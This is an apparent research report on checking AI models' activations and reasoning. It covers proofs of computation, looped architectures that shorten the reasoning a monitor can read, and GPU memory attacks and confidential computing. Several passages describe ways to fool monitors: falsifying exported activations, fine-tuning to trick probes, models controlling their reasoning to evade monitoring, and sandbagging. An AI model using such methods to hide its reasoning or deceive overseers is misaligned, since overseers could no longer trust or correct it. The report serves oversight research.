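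Karvonen and colleagues also developed a partial remedy, Token-DiFR, which checks the choice of tokens. A model that picks each token partly at random gets the randomness from a seed. An overseer that knows the seed can predict what the model should have written, and in their tests more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Text from another source would soon diverge from the prediction. This check doesn't need activations, but it needed about 300 tokens to detect the 4-bit model, compared with two for Activation-DiFR.

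Even a perfect match of tokens doesn't prove that the conversation took place, because the developer could give the declared model an invented prompt and export its real reply. To rule this out, an overseer needs a separate record of what the service received and sent, such as users' own copies or logs from the traffic recorder that Cankaya and colleagues propose. METR made a similar check when it compared transcripts with the agents' message board.

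A passed check also doesn't prove that the declared model is the one customers use. Song describes the proofs as being about whether the provider holds a valid record of the computation, "not about which GPU executed what". Song doesn't consider this a serious gap, because producing a valid record afterwards takes at least as much computation as running the model honestly. Karvonen and colleagues make the same argument about fingerprints.

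The argument is convincing for a hosting company that wants to save money by running a cheaper model, but much less so for a developer that wants to hide what its model is computing. That developer might gladly pay for some extra computing, which would cost very little if the overseer asked for only a few thousand records. Requiring a fingerprint with every reply, before the developer knows which replies the overseer will check, would make cheating more expensive but still possible.

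Finally, genuine activations can still mislead, as they did in the sandbagging games. The value of r in the sampling formula can therefore be close to 1 for activations from the wrong input and close to 0 for activations from a real model with deceptive internals.

### Why checking depends on cooperation

Karvonen and colleagues state that their methods can't verify a provider that keeps its weights secret. Song adds that the checker needs the complete text, including any hidden instructions, and sometimes the random seed. A customer of a closed model has none of these, and an outside overseer has them only if the developer chooses to share them or the law requires it to.

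The methods that don't require a copy of the weights need the developer's help in other ways. In the path method, the developer has to reveal the numbers the overseer picks. For a rerun in an enclave, the developer has to store the activations and load the weights. Only the developer can produce a cryptographic proof, because nobody else has the secret data that go into it. In each case, someone must also make sure that the published commitment belongs to the right model. Anchuri and colleagues assume that this was done correctly at the end of training.

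An overseer that collected activations without the developer's help could use these methods to check them only if it had also obtained the weights and the text. It might have less reason to suspect falsification, but it would still need to know which model produced the activations and whether its own recording was accurate.

Developers have their own reasons to cooperate. Karvonen and colleagues point to a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes made its models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Routine reruns could catch such faults sooner. Rinberg and colleagues, whose team also includes an Anthropic employee, use reruns to detect an intruder who smuggles a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in ordinary replies. They estimate that their check would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more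 than 200 days.

One design puts the checks on a separate server with isolated hardware and software. A developer that had built such a server for its own security would already have much of what an overseer needs. The overseer would still have to trust the server, unless the two controlled it jointly.

### Cheats that nobody has tested

Most of these experiments simulate a company that cuts costs. The researchers compressed a model, swapped it for another, changed the prompt or altered the sampling settings, and then measured how often the check detected the change. There is strong evidence that reruns detect these changes, and different teams have reached similar results with different methods.

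The cases that would most worry an overseer have received less attention. A developer might train its model slightly further so that a probe gives a reassuring reading, then declare the original model but export activations from the altered one. Ong and colleagues expect such slight additional training to be hard to detect. Anchuri and colleagues' comparison of two versions of Llama 2 is encouraging, but the chat version had gone through far more training than a developer would need to change a probe's reading.

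The tests also left out techniques that modern services use, such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Karvonen and colleagues propose a check that covers speculative decoding, but neither they nor Ong and colleagues tested one. The largest model in the fingerprint tests was Llama 3.1 70B, and the largest in the path and enclave tests had 14 billion parameters.

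False alarms would also matter more at the scale of a real service. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, an overseer that checks 100,000 honest replies will get about 1,000 false alarms. It can reduce random errors by checking more tokens from each flagged reply, but that won't help if the cause is a harmless difference in the developer's hardware or software, because the difference will affect every token. The overseer would then have to ask the developer how it runs the model and repeat the check on the same set-up.

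## Architecture studies: models whose internals are hard to read

Genuine activations are of little use to an overseer who can't interpret them. A model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers and the paths information takes between them, partly determines how hard its activations are to interpret. In September 2026, reports about the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra started a public dispute over how much of a model's reasoning people will still be able to follow.

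### Side effects and deliberate hiding

Some models are hard to read because of design choices that make them more efficient or better. The open-weight model Nanbeige4.2-3B sends each token through the same layers twice, which improves its answers without adding weights. Google's DiffusionGemma refines many tokens at once over several rounds, and carries lists of numbers from one round to the next along with the words. Both do more computation outside the text than a comparable ordinary model, but there is no evidence that their developers meant to make them harder to inspect.

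The clearest public case of deliberate hiding is OpenAI's decision to hide most of its models' raw reasoning text from users, starting with its first reasoning model, o1-preview. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that the main reason was to protect the reasoning from pressure to supervise it, since a model trained to have presentable thoughts may learn to leave out the bad ones. A secondary reason was to stop others from training their own models on it. OpenAI can still read the raw reasoning, and it gave some to METR during the August investigation.

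On present evidence, the opacity of Astra's architecture is a side effect of its design. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, points out that obscuring part of a model's reasoning also makes the model harder for competitors to copy. That would benefit OpenAI commercially, but it doesn't show that OpenAI chose the design for that reason, and efficiency is enough to explain the choice.

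### Recurrent depth

In an ordinary model, each token goes through every layer once before the model picks the next token. In a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, each token goes through some or all of the layers several times, with the same weights each time.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, uses Nanbeige as an example of a model that reuses its layers. Activations pass through its 22 layers twice before it writes each token, with no text produced between the passes. This takes about as much computation as a model with 44 different layers, but needs only half as many layer weights.

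A looped model still outputs a token after each set of passes, and it can still write out a chain of thought. Other experimental designs go much further. COCONUT, for example, feeds its final activations straight back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, so it can reason for many steps without writing anything. The press reports about Astra describe looping, the much milder change.

Estimates of the efficiency gains from looping differ widely. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a September 2026 comparison in which looping cut the training needed for the same quality by about 7% to 18%, with computation per token, number of weights and memory held roughly equal. The second range is probably the better guide because that comparison was fairer to ordinary models.

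### What is known about Astra's design

The Information, a technology publication, first reported that Astra used recurrent depth, or looping, citing a person familiar with its development. Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn writes that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, but Pachocki mentions only depth in his quoted statement. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses looping, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

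| Detail | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Astra writes out reasoning before it answers | OpenAI's system card |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement, which gives no figures |
| It applies some of its layers repeatedly | Press reports |
| The number of passes | Unpublished; one outside guess is three or four |
| Whether OpenAI could easily raise that number | Unpublished |

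The guess comes from *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a blog post written before the model's release. It assumes that a looped model would have fewer layers than GPT-4, so the model would stay within Pachocki's limit even with three or four passes.

### Less to read in Astra's reasoning

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One group of tests measured how well a model can control that reasoning. Each test paired an exam question with an odd instruction for the reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. A model that can follow such instructions may also be able to keep incriminating content out of its reasoning. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1%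 for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

Britain's AISI tested how well Astra solves competition mathematics without written reasoning. It reported the result as a time horizon, roughly how long people need for problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if it had seen some of the problems in training.

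OpenAI also tested ordinary conditions, in which nobody asked the model to hide anything. A second model read Astra's reasoning and tried to infer facts about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The second model did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths, mainly because Astra tended to write shorter and less informative reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more. When told to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning that a task depended on.

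### The dispute over the cause

Redwood Research, the safety group that took part in METR's investigation, suspects that architecture contributed to the decline. In a September post, it wrote that the cause is unclear but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

Redwood is more worried about later models. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on Redwood's research into depth and is now at METR, pointed out that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" that OpenAI could easily turn up. He asked whether Astra could run at much greater depth with little or no extra training, and whether its design would make greater depth an obvious next step. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, which other companies might follow and extend.

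Published models give mixed evidence on how far the number of passes could usefully increase. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two because a third brought only small gains, and further passes made training slower and less stable. ByteDance's Ouro makes four. An experimental model from 2025 can make 64. Its scores on a simpler test levelled off at about eight passes, but it continued to improve on mathematics and programming with more. It has only 3.5 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about how many passes would be worthwhile in a frontier model.

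OpenAI attributes the decline mostly to greater capability. Pachocki gives three causes: models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them solve more without writing anything down. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It found that this control increases with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning.

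The system card rules out architecture as the cause of greater control, but doesn't rule it out for any improvement in the ability to work without written reasoning, which extra depth should improve most directly. If depth improved that ability, the correlation OpenAI found would look the same.

A rough calculation suggests that a change in depth within Pachocki's limit could account for much of the increase in time horizon from Sol to Astra, which AISI measured as 8.6-fold. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites experiments on open-weight models in which models with 1.3 times as many layers had twice the time horizon. By that rule, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about six. But the rule is uncertain, repeated layers probably help less than new ones, and OpenAI hasn't published Sol's depth, so the calculation can't show that depth caused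 the increase.

Raschka argues that looping alone doesn't suppress written reasoning. A looped model still has to write text for long calculations, and extra passes are much like extra layers, which developers have been adding for years. Capable models also write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna is smaller than Sol and uses about 80% more tokens for similar results, but few people would call Sol much less interpretable because it writes less.

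He is probably right that shorter reasoning isn't evidence of concealment, but whatever the cause, it gives a monitor less to examine. The cause matters more for deciding how to respond. If depth is making the reasoning shorter, companies could agree to limit depth, but a limit would achieve little if the reasoning is getting shorter because models are more capable in general.

### Counting the steps between words

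A limit on depth requires a way to measure it. Counting layers doesn't work well because designs differ in what a layer contains. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation between two points that people can read. In an ordinary language model, those points are tokens.

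They break the computation into simple operations on at most two numbers each. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a computer can add two pairs at once and then add the two results. Adding 1,024 numbers takes ten steps, since log₂ 1,024 = 10.

Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

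- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by its weights and sets negative results to zero, which takes 2 steps.
- The second multiplies (1 step), adds four numbers (2 steps) and sets negative results to zero (1 step), for a total of 4.
- The output multiplies (1 step) and adds four numbers (2 steps), for a total of 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. This is an upper limit, because there might be a shorter way to compute the same result. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits of 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. They also published a program that does the calculation in seconds, although its results are about 28% too high.

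A model's opaque depth depends on which points in its computation count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts DiffusionGemma's opaque depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if nobody can interpret the numbers it carries between rounds, and at 1.1 times if people can.

Redwood's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) replaces this judgement with a rule. A point counts as readable if the model learned to produce it by imitating text or other material that people understand, if its vocabulary still consists of tokens learned in that way, and if nobody has changed the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data. DiffusionGemma's intermediate states fail this test. Anyone who knows the design and the training plan can apply the rule before training starts. The drawback is that written reasoning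 still counts as readable even if later training turns it into gibberish.

For a standard model, Redwood's September post gives this approximation:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, D is the number of values each layer passes on per token, and T is the text's length in tokens. The brackets mean rounding up. In a made-up model with 20 layers, D = 1,024 and T = 4,096, the logarithms are 10 and 12, so each layer adds 40 + 12 + 17 = 69 steps.

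| Made-up model | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 20 layers | 20 × 69 | 1,380 |
| Looped, the same 20 layers applied twice | 2 × 20 × 69 | 2,760 |
| Ordinary, 40 layers | 40 × 69 | 2,760 |
| 20 layers, reasoning for 1,000 rounds without text | 1,000 × 20 × 69 | 1,380,000 |

The looped model is exactly as deep as an ordinary 40-layer model, which supports Raschka's comparison. The last row shows why Redwood fears a gradual move towards reasoning without text. According to Redwood, no open-weight model that writes out its reasoning has a depth above 17,000, and the depth of such models has increased only slowly. Even doubling the depth by looping would therefore equal years of ordinary growth.

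Redwood thinks the measure overstates the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which performs a long series of very small calculations. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, reports that the specialists he consulted think a limit on depth gives little assurance unless the limit is very low. If they are right, a company could report a modest depth for a model that can still do a worrying amount of reasoning between words.

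### Asking companies to disclose it

Sheffield and colleagues argue that developers should track and report the depth of their models. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, goes further and asks companies that explore such designs to share evidence of how both architecture and training affect monitoring.

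The idea builds on earlier advice from within the industry. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitoring. In its non-binding *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advised companies to prefer, other things being equal, architectures that need written reasoning for long problems until other methods offer similar insight.

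Depth is a good candidate for disclosure because it is a single number that reveals little about how a model works. It should come with the greatest depth at which the model still performs well, because depth alone isn't enough to answer Greenblatt's question about the dial. Sheffield and colleagues also want companies to disclose when they train a model on the outputs of a much deeper one, because the shallower model might inherit some of the deeper model's dangers.

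A depth figure can't replace tests of the finished model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four measures for these tests: how natural the written reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems in it, and how much the reasoning helps monitors. It also calls for outside access to the reasoning. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published all four measures.

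Outsiders would also need a way to check the figure. They can calculate it for an open-weight model, but have to take Pachocki's word for Astra's. A developer could let an auditor verify the figure by showing them the code that defines the model, without handing over the weights.

### Activations in a looped model

As written reasoning becomes less informative, activations become more valuable. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring for this reason, and Pachocki sees great value in combining it with monitoring written reasoning.

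Looping produces more activations, and a developer can still export them. Nanbeige has 22 layers but produces 44 sets of activations per token, and Ouro, which applies 48 layers four times, produces 192. If Llama 3 70B made two passes through all its layers, a full export would grow from 1.3 to 2.6 megabytes per token.

The activations may also mean different things on different passes. Layer 10's input has been through nine layers on the first pass and 31 on the second (all 22 layers, then the first nine again). The model performed worse when Nanbeige's developers let both passes share the results it stores from earlier tokens. This suggests that the passes aren't interchangeable, so a probe fitted to layer 10 on the first pass could give wrong readings on the second. The overseer should fit and test a probe for each pass it wants to monitor.

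Some designs let the number of passes vary. In Mixture-of-Recursions, a small component decides how many times each token goes through the repeated layers, so the same word may get one pass in one sentence and three in another. An export from such a model has to record the pass as well as the layer. Recomputation could also become harder, because a tiny rounding difference might give a token three passes instead of two, and an honest developer's record would then no longer match the overseer's.

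*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* suggests that a looped model may be slightly easier to monitor than an equally deep model with separate layers, because reusing the same weights on every pass gives it less freedom. Nobody seems to have tested this on a frontier model.

### Why probes need refitting

Even in an ordinary model, the numbers in an activation have no fixed meaning, because training adjusts the weights only until the output is good, and many internal arrangements produce equally good output. The 500th number might help represent deception in one model and French grammar in another.

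Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and a model's lies tend to produce (2, 0). A probe with coefficients (1, −1) and no offset computes 2 − 0 = 2, which the sigmoid function σ converts to a 0.88 probability that the model is lying. If the next version of the model holds the same information in the opposite order, a lie tends to produce (0, 2). The old probe then computes 0 − 2 = −2 and gives a probability of 0.12, even though the signal is as strong as before. Refitting the probe on labelled examples from the new version would give coefficients of (−1, 1) and correct the error.

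Real models spread each property over many numbers, so an outdated probe is more likely to become unreliable than to reverse completely. Light further training may leave the probe usable, because the model starts from its old weights. But even small changes to the weights can spread through every part of a model, as they did between the two versions of Llama 2 that Anchuri and colleagues compared. If a model is trained from scratch, there is little reason to expect an old probe to work at all.

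A model's name isn't a reliable guide to when probes need refitting. OpenAI's system card notes that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than those tested at launch. An overseer needs to know when the weights change, so that it can test its probes on labelled examples each time.

Refitting doesn't have to take much data. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, 100 labelled transcripts were enough to detect most familiar kinds of lies. But the overseer needs to run those examples through the new version, or have someone else do it.

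### With and without the developer's help

Developers routinely have much of the information an overseer needs to interpret activations. The table compares what a cooperating developer could supply with what a monitor would have to work out if it collected the data without the developer's cooperation. The comparison is based on how these models work, and no experiment has measured how well such a monitor would do.

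| Question | A cooperating developer can supply | An uninvited monitor must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the model produced these numbers? | Layer names and documentation | The layer, from unlabelled data |
| Which pass do they come from? | The number of passes and a label for each | Whether two records come from two layers or from one layer used twice |
| Which text was the model processing? | The exact prompt and reply | The matching text, if it can get it at all |
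| Has the model changed? | Version numbers and notice of updates | Changes in the data, which could also come from a change in users |
| What do the numbers mean? | Labelled activations, or the chance to run labelled examples | Their meaning, without known cases to learn from |

The last question is the hardest to answer without help. A monitor might collect millions of activations and find that they form clear groups, but it couldn't tell from the numbers alone whether a group represented deception or a change of language. It may also have to deal with a scrambled memory layout first.

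Open-weight models are the main exception, because the monitor can download the same weights, fit its probes on its own machines and apply them to the activations it collects, provided the operator hasn't altered the model. For a closed model, it would help if the monitor could send ordinary queries, because it would at least know which text produced some of the activations.

A cooperating developer can also get the documentation wrong, or falsify it. An overseer with the weights can rerun the model to check the documented layer names and pass labels. Without the weights, it can request activations on its own examples and check whether a probe separates those examples as expected. This test also helps guard against genuine but misleading activations.

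### How far the design alone can take an overseer

An overseer with a correct description of a model's architecture can calculate how many steps the model can take between tokens, how many activations it produces, and whether information can pass from one token to the next without appearing in the text. The answers are the same for any weights, so a regulator could ask for them before a company spends money on training.

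The description doesn't show how much of that depth a trained model uses, or for what. Training can make one model far better than another of the same depth at solving problems without written reasoning, which is OpenAI's explanation for Astra. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that even a readable point in the computation is only a snapshot, and may not explain how the model reached its answer. The design also doesn't show why a company chose it. A company could use a loop because it saves memory or because it leaves less to read, and the design would look the same. Any claim about intent would therefore need other evidence, such as internal documents.

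## Hardware studies: reading GPU memory without the operator's help

An overseer that collects activations without the operator's help has to get them from the machines that run the model, which do most of their computing on GPUs. Security researchers have been finding ways to read GPU memory for at least ten years, usually to warn companies that someone could steal their data. They weren't studying oversight, but their work is the best public evidence on whether an uninvited overseer could read a running model's internals.

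### What a GPU holds while a model runs

Each processing unit in a GPU has roughly 200 kilobytes of very fast memory, and all the units share a much larger main memory. An A100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2020, has 80 GB of main memory, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). *RoMe* (2025) divides the data a language model uses into weights, activations and the key-value cache, which stores results from earlier tokens.

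Weights, cache and activations differ greatly in size. *BOOST* (2026) gives figures for DeepSeek R1, a large open-weight model. Its weights take up 670 GB, more than eight A100s can hold, and its cache adds about 1 GB for each user with a 32,000-token conversation. Activations are much smaller. If a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B serves 256 users at once, each layer passes on 256 × 8,192 numbers per step, or about 4 MB at two bytes per number.

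### Three places to watch from

An observer might control the software that runs the host machine, use a program or machine that shares hardware with the model, or have physical access to the server.

Host software offers the most direct view of GPU memory. Developers often rent a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a cloud company's host. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reports that on NVIDIA's H100, the host's administrators can freely read and change the GPU's memory unless confidential computing is on. This requires administrator rights, which an outside overseer wouldn't have, but no security flaw. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes an earlier attack called TunnelS, in which a host with modified drivers copied the contents of GPU memory at high speed while the model kept running.

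A neighbour has much less control to start with. Older GPUs often left one program's data in memory, where the next program could read it. In *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016) used an ordinary account to recover images and text left behind by Google Chrome and Adobe Reader. This also worked on virtual machines, when a new customer received a GPU that someone else had just used. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that another program could recover a language model's responses from data leaked from a GPU's small local memory. Clearing memory before another program gets it usually fixes this kind of flaw, and manufacturers have patched many cases, according to the survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024).

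*GPUBreach* (2026) uses Rowhammer, a way of disturbing memory cells by repeatedly accessing the cells next to them, to give a program access to everything in the memory of a GPU it shares. The program copied the weights of models with about 7 billion parameters, some 16 GB each, in about a minute and a half. Another 15 minutes of statistical comparison identified which of four model families the weights came from, even after fine-tuning. The paper leaves to future work whether a working model could be rebuilt from the copy. The attack also requires running a program on the same GPU as the model, and a frontier developer probably rents or owns whole GPUs.

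Jain and colleagues warn that another customer's GPU on the same high-speed network might also be able to reach the model's memory.

An observer with physical access can attach equipment to the server. Hermes, an attack cited by Jain and colleagues, recorded traffic on PCIe, the connection between a server's main processor and its GPU, and reconstructed neural networks exactly from it. The weights cross this connection when the service starts, but most activations stay on the GPU, so the same tap would reveal little about the model's internal state during a conversation. Activations do travel between machines when a developer splits a model across several servers, which is one reason some verification proposals include network taps.

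The main memory of a data-centre GPU is much harder to tap, because it sits inside the same sealed package as the processor. Gu and colleagues say that opening the package to probe the memory is technically difficult and would probably destroy the chip.

### Why weights are easier to collect

The most complete recoveries in these studies were of weights. Jain and colleagues explain that weights are an easy target because common software such as PyTorch and vLLM places them in large, unbroken regions of memory, keeps them there for as long as the service runs, and reads them in the same order every time. An observer in any of the three positions sees only raw bytes, without the software's record of what is stored where, but can work out that record because the data is so regular.

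| | Weights | Key-value cache | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in memory | As long as the service runs | Usually as long as the request | Often less than a millisecond |
| Changes | None | Grows with each token | New values at every layer and token |
| Layout | Large, regular regions | Often scattered blocks | Reused working space |
| Whose data | The developer's | One user's, stored beside others' | Many users' in one batch |

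According to a calculation in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a model with 70 billion parameters has to read about 140 GB of weights to write one token, which takes about 70 milliseconds at 2 terabytes per second. Divided among 80 layers, that is less than a millisecond per layer, and less still if several GPUs share the work. The next layer can then overwrite the results, so activations have to be copied within that time. In the minute and a half that the GPUBreach program needed to copy a small model, the larger model would write almost 1,300 tokens, so a copy of its activations made that slowly would mix fragments from many different moments.

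An observer would also need the server's records to tell whose activations it had, because a server handles many users' requests together and the mix changes as requests start and finish. The activations for one reply may be spread over several GPUs, and some never reach main memory. For example, Flash Attention, a widely used way of computing the attention step, keeps its intermediate results in the fast memory on the chip. But the activations passed between layers, which probes normally use, usually do go through main memory.

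The key-value cache might be a better target. The model computes it from the activations at each layer, so it may hold much of the same information, and it lasts longer. *NebulaSD* (2026) points out that new tokens add entries to the cache but leave most of the old ones unchanged. A slow copy would therefore lose less. But one request's cache may be scattered over many separate blocks, and an observer would need the server's map to reassemble them. The observer would also have to fit new probes to the cached data.

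No public study has shown anyone continuously monitoring a frontier model's activations by reading GPU memory without the operator's help.

An observer with stolen weights and the text of a conversation could recompute the activations instead of reading them from GPU memory, but stealing the weights is the theft developers most want to prevent.

### How confidential computing shuts the host out

Confidential computing prevents the host from reading the customer's data. The customer's virtual machine runs on the main processor in encrypted memory and sends commands to the GPU over an encrypted connection. A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from reading the protected part of the GPU's memory.

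Before sending anything secret, the customer needs to know that the protection is really on. That is the purpose of attestation, which works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a unique private key into each GPU, where no software can read it.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks that NVIDIA has signed its firmware and records hashes of the firmware and important settings.
3. The GPU signs a report containing these hashes. The main processor signs a similar report about the virtual machine.
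4. The customer's verifier checks the signatures and compares the hashes with approved values.
5. If everything matches, the customer releases its secrets, such as the key that decrypts the model's weights.

Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, as NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains. It shows the customer which software started, but not whether that software reports activations accurately, so an overseer that relied on attestation would also have to inspect the software.

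Gu and colleagues tested the firewall on an H100 by trying to read about 4.2 million addresses from the host. With confidential computing on, 99.78% returned zero and 1,042 returned some other value. NVIDIA hasn't documented what most of these registers do. Gu and colleagues also found that some details of the commands sent to the GPU travelled unencrypted, and that the time a transfer took could reveal its approximate size. A host might use these leaks to learn when the model was active, but the commands themselves and the data stayed encrypted on the paths the researchers could examine. They couldn't assess the path that NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software uses.

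The main processor is a weak point. Researchers published physical attacks on some processor enclaves in 2025, and Gu and colleagues also cite a series of flaws in AMD's and Intel's enclaves.

### Whether the GPU encrypts its own memory

The sources disagree about whether data are encrypted in GPU memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes them as encrypted, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) also says that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation encrypts memory. Jain and colleagues say that the hardware controls access to the memory but leaves its contents unencrypted. Gu and colleagues say the same of the H100, from the earlier Hopper generation, and attribute this to the GPU's need to work on unencrypted data.

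Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) cover the B200, the data-centre Blackwell chip, and the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips sit outside the processor's package. The two entries are almost identical, but the one for the RTX PRO 6000 adds that the GPU encrypts its exchanges with external memory. The entries for the B200 and Hopper don't mention this encryption.

The difference makes sense given the attacks NVIDIA is trying to stop. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, promise protection against "basic physical attacks", such as a device inserted into a connection, and exclude sophisticated ones. An attacker can tap the wires leading to external memory chips, but tapping memory inside the package is much harder. The white paper describes encryption on every path in and out of the GPU. It mentions keys for "GPU memories" in passing,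 but doesn't specify whether these encrypt stored data or only transfers.

Some Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory, but the B200 most likely doesn't, though NVIDIA never states this plainly in these documents. It makes little practical difference to an overseer, because the firewall blocks the host from reading the memory either way. Unencrypted memory would help only someone who could open the package without breaking the chip.

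### What the protection costs

Jain and colleagues put the slowdown from confidential computing at about 10% to 20%, and say that most AI services run without it. Newer measurements suggest that the slowdown is no longer a good reason to leave it off.

| Measurement | Hardware | Work | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Inference | 4% to 8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference, well configured | About 1% to 3% |
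| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference, stock software | 30% to 40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10% to 13% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Inference | 1.0% to 7.5% |

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Most of the large slowdown with stock software came from how the software sends commands to the GPU. Each command takes at least 12 microseconds longer because it goes through an encrypted channel. In an artificial test with 181 commands per step, sending them one by one made the work 2.4 times slower. Bundling them into a single submission reduced the slowdown to 4%.

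Both groups that produced the Blackwell figures have an interest in keeping them low. NVIDIA sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai. But their results are similar, and Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported figures for the older H100 that aren't much higher. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the security worked.

A more important drawback for an overseer is that confidential computing disables detailed profiling by design, because the tools engineers use to find slow code could also leak protected data. The GPU turns off its performance counters and restricts remote management to basic information about the card's health. A development mode turns the counters back on, but according to NVIDIA's release notes, a GPU in this mode will fail attestation. A customer who checks attestation would therefore see it fail if the operator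 secretly switched this mode on.

### Scrambling the weights

CloakLM is meant as a defense for when attackers get past these protections or a service doesn't use them. It changes how the serving software arranges a model in memory, and needs no new hardware. It restricts traffic between the processor and the GPU to slow copying, shuffles the weights within and between layers, and scatters the pieces across physical memory. The model's own software keeps a map to find the pieces, but someone who copies the raw memory gets fragments in no useful order.

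Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on Llama and Qwen models and report "near-native performance". They describe its aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". CloakLM doesn't encrypt anything, and it doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the developer's serving system or can read the map.

CloakLM also scrambles only the weights, so activations would be no harder to find than before. But an uninvited overseer might want to inspect the weights too, for example to check that a developer runs the model it declared. GPUBreach could identify model families because the layers' locations were known, and CloakLM hides those locations from overseers as well as thieves.

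### One defence against thieves and overseers

GPU security can't distinguish between a thief and a regulator who has good reasons for reading memory without authorisation, so any weakness left open for the regulator would also be open to criminals and foreign intelligence agencies. Stolen weights are useful for years, so developers have good reason to close such gaps, and most people worried about AI risk would want them to.

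Each generation of hardware also narrows the gaps. On eight-GPU Hopper systems, traffic between GPUs remained unencrypted even with protection on. Blackwell encrypts it across up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the next generation, Vera Rubin, as a single protected domain of 72 GPUs. If developers adopt these systems widely, a method that can read GPU memory without permission today might stop working within one hardware generation.

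Cooperative access is still possible under confidential computing. The developer can run software inside the protected virtual machine that reads activations, encrypts them and sends them to an overseer, without showing anything to the cloud company. Confidential computing closes the easiest route for collecting data from outside but leaves exports almost unaffected, so the two designs differ more than they would without it.

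### Power, timing and other coarse signals

An observer that can't read memory may still learn something from a machine's physical behaviour. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider sensors that measure the electricity going into AI servers. An inspector could estimate how much power a developer's declared computing should need and compare that with the measured power. Power use over time might also help to distinguish a long training run from a service that answers users, because demand for the service rises and falls during the day.

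Confidential computing does little to hide a GPU's power use. Asad and Grunseid found that energy use was about the same with the protection on, and sometimes slightly lower because the GPU spent more time waiting. But a power meter gives only one number for billions of calculations. A harmful reply and a harmless one of the same length would use about the same amount of electricity, so an overseer couldn't infer the content of the model's reasoning from the meter.

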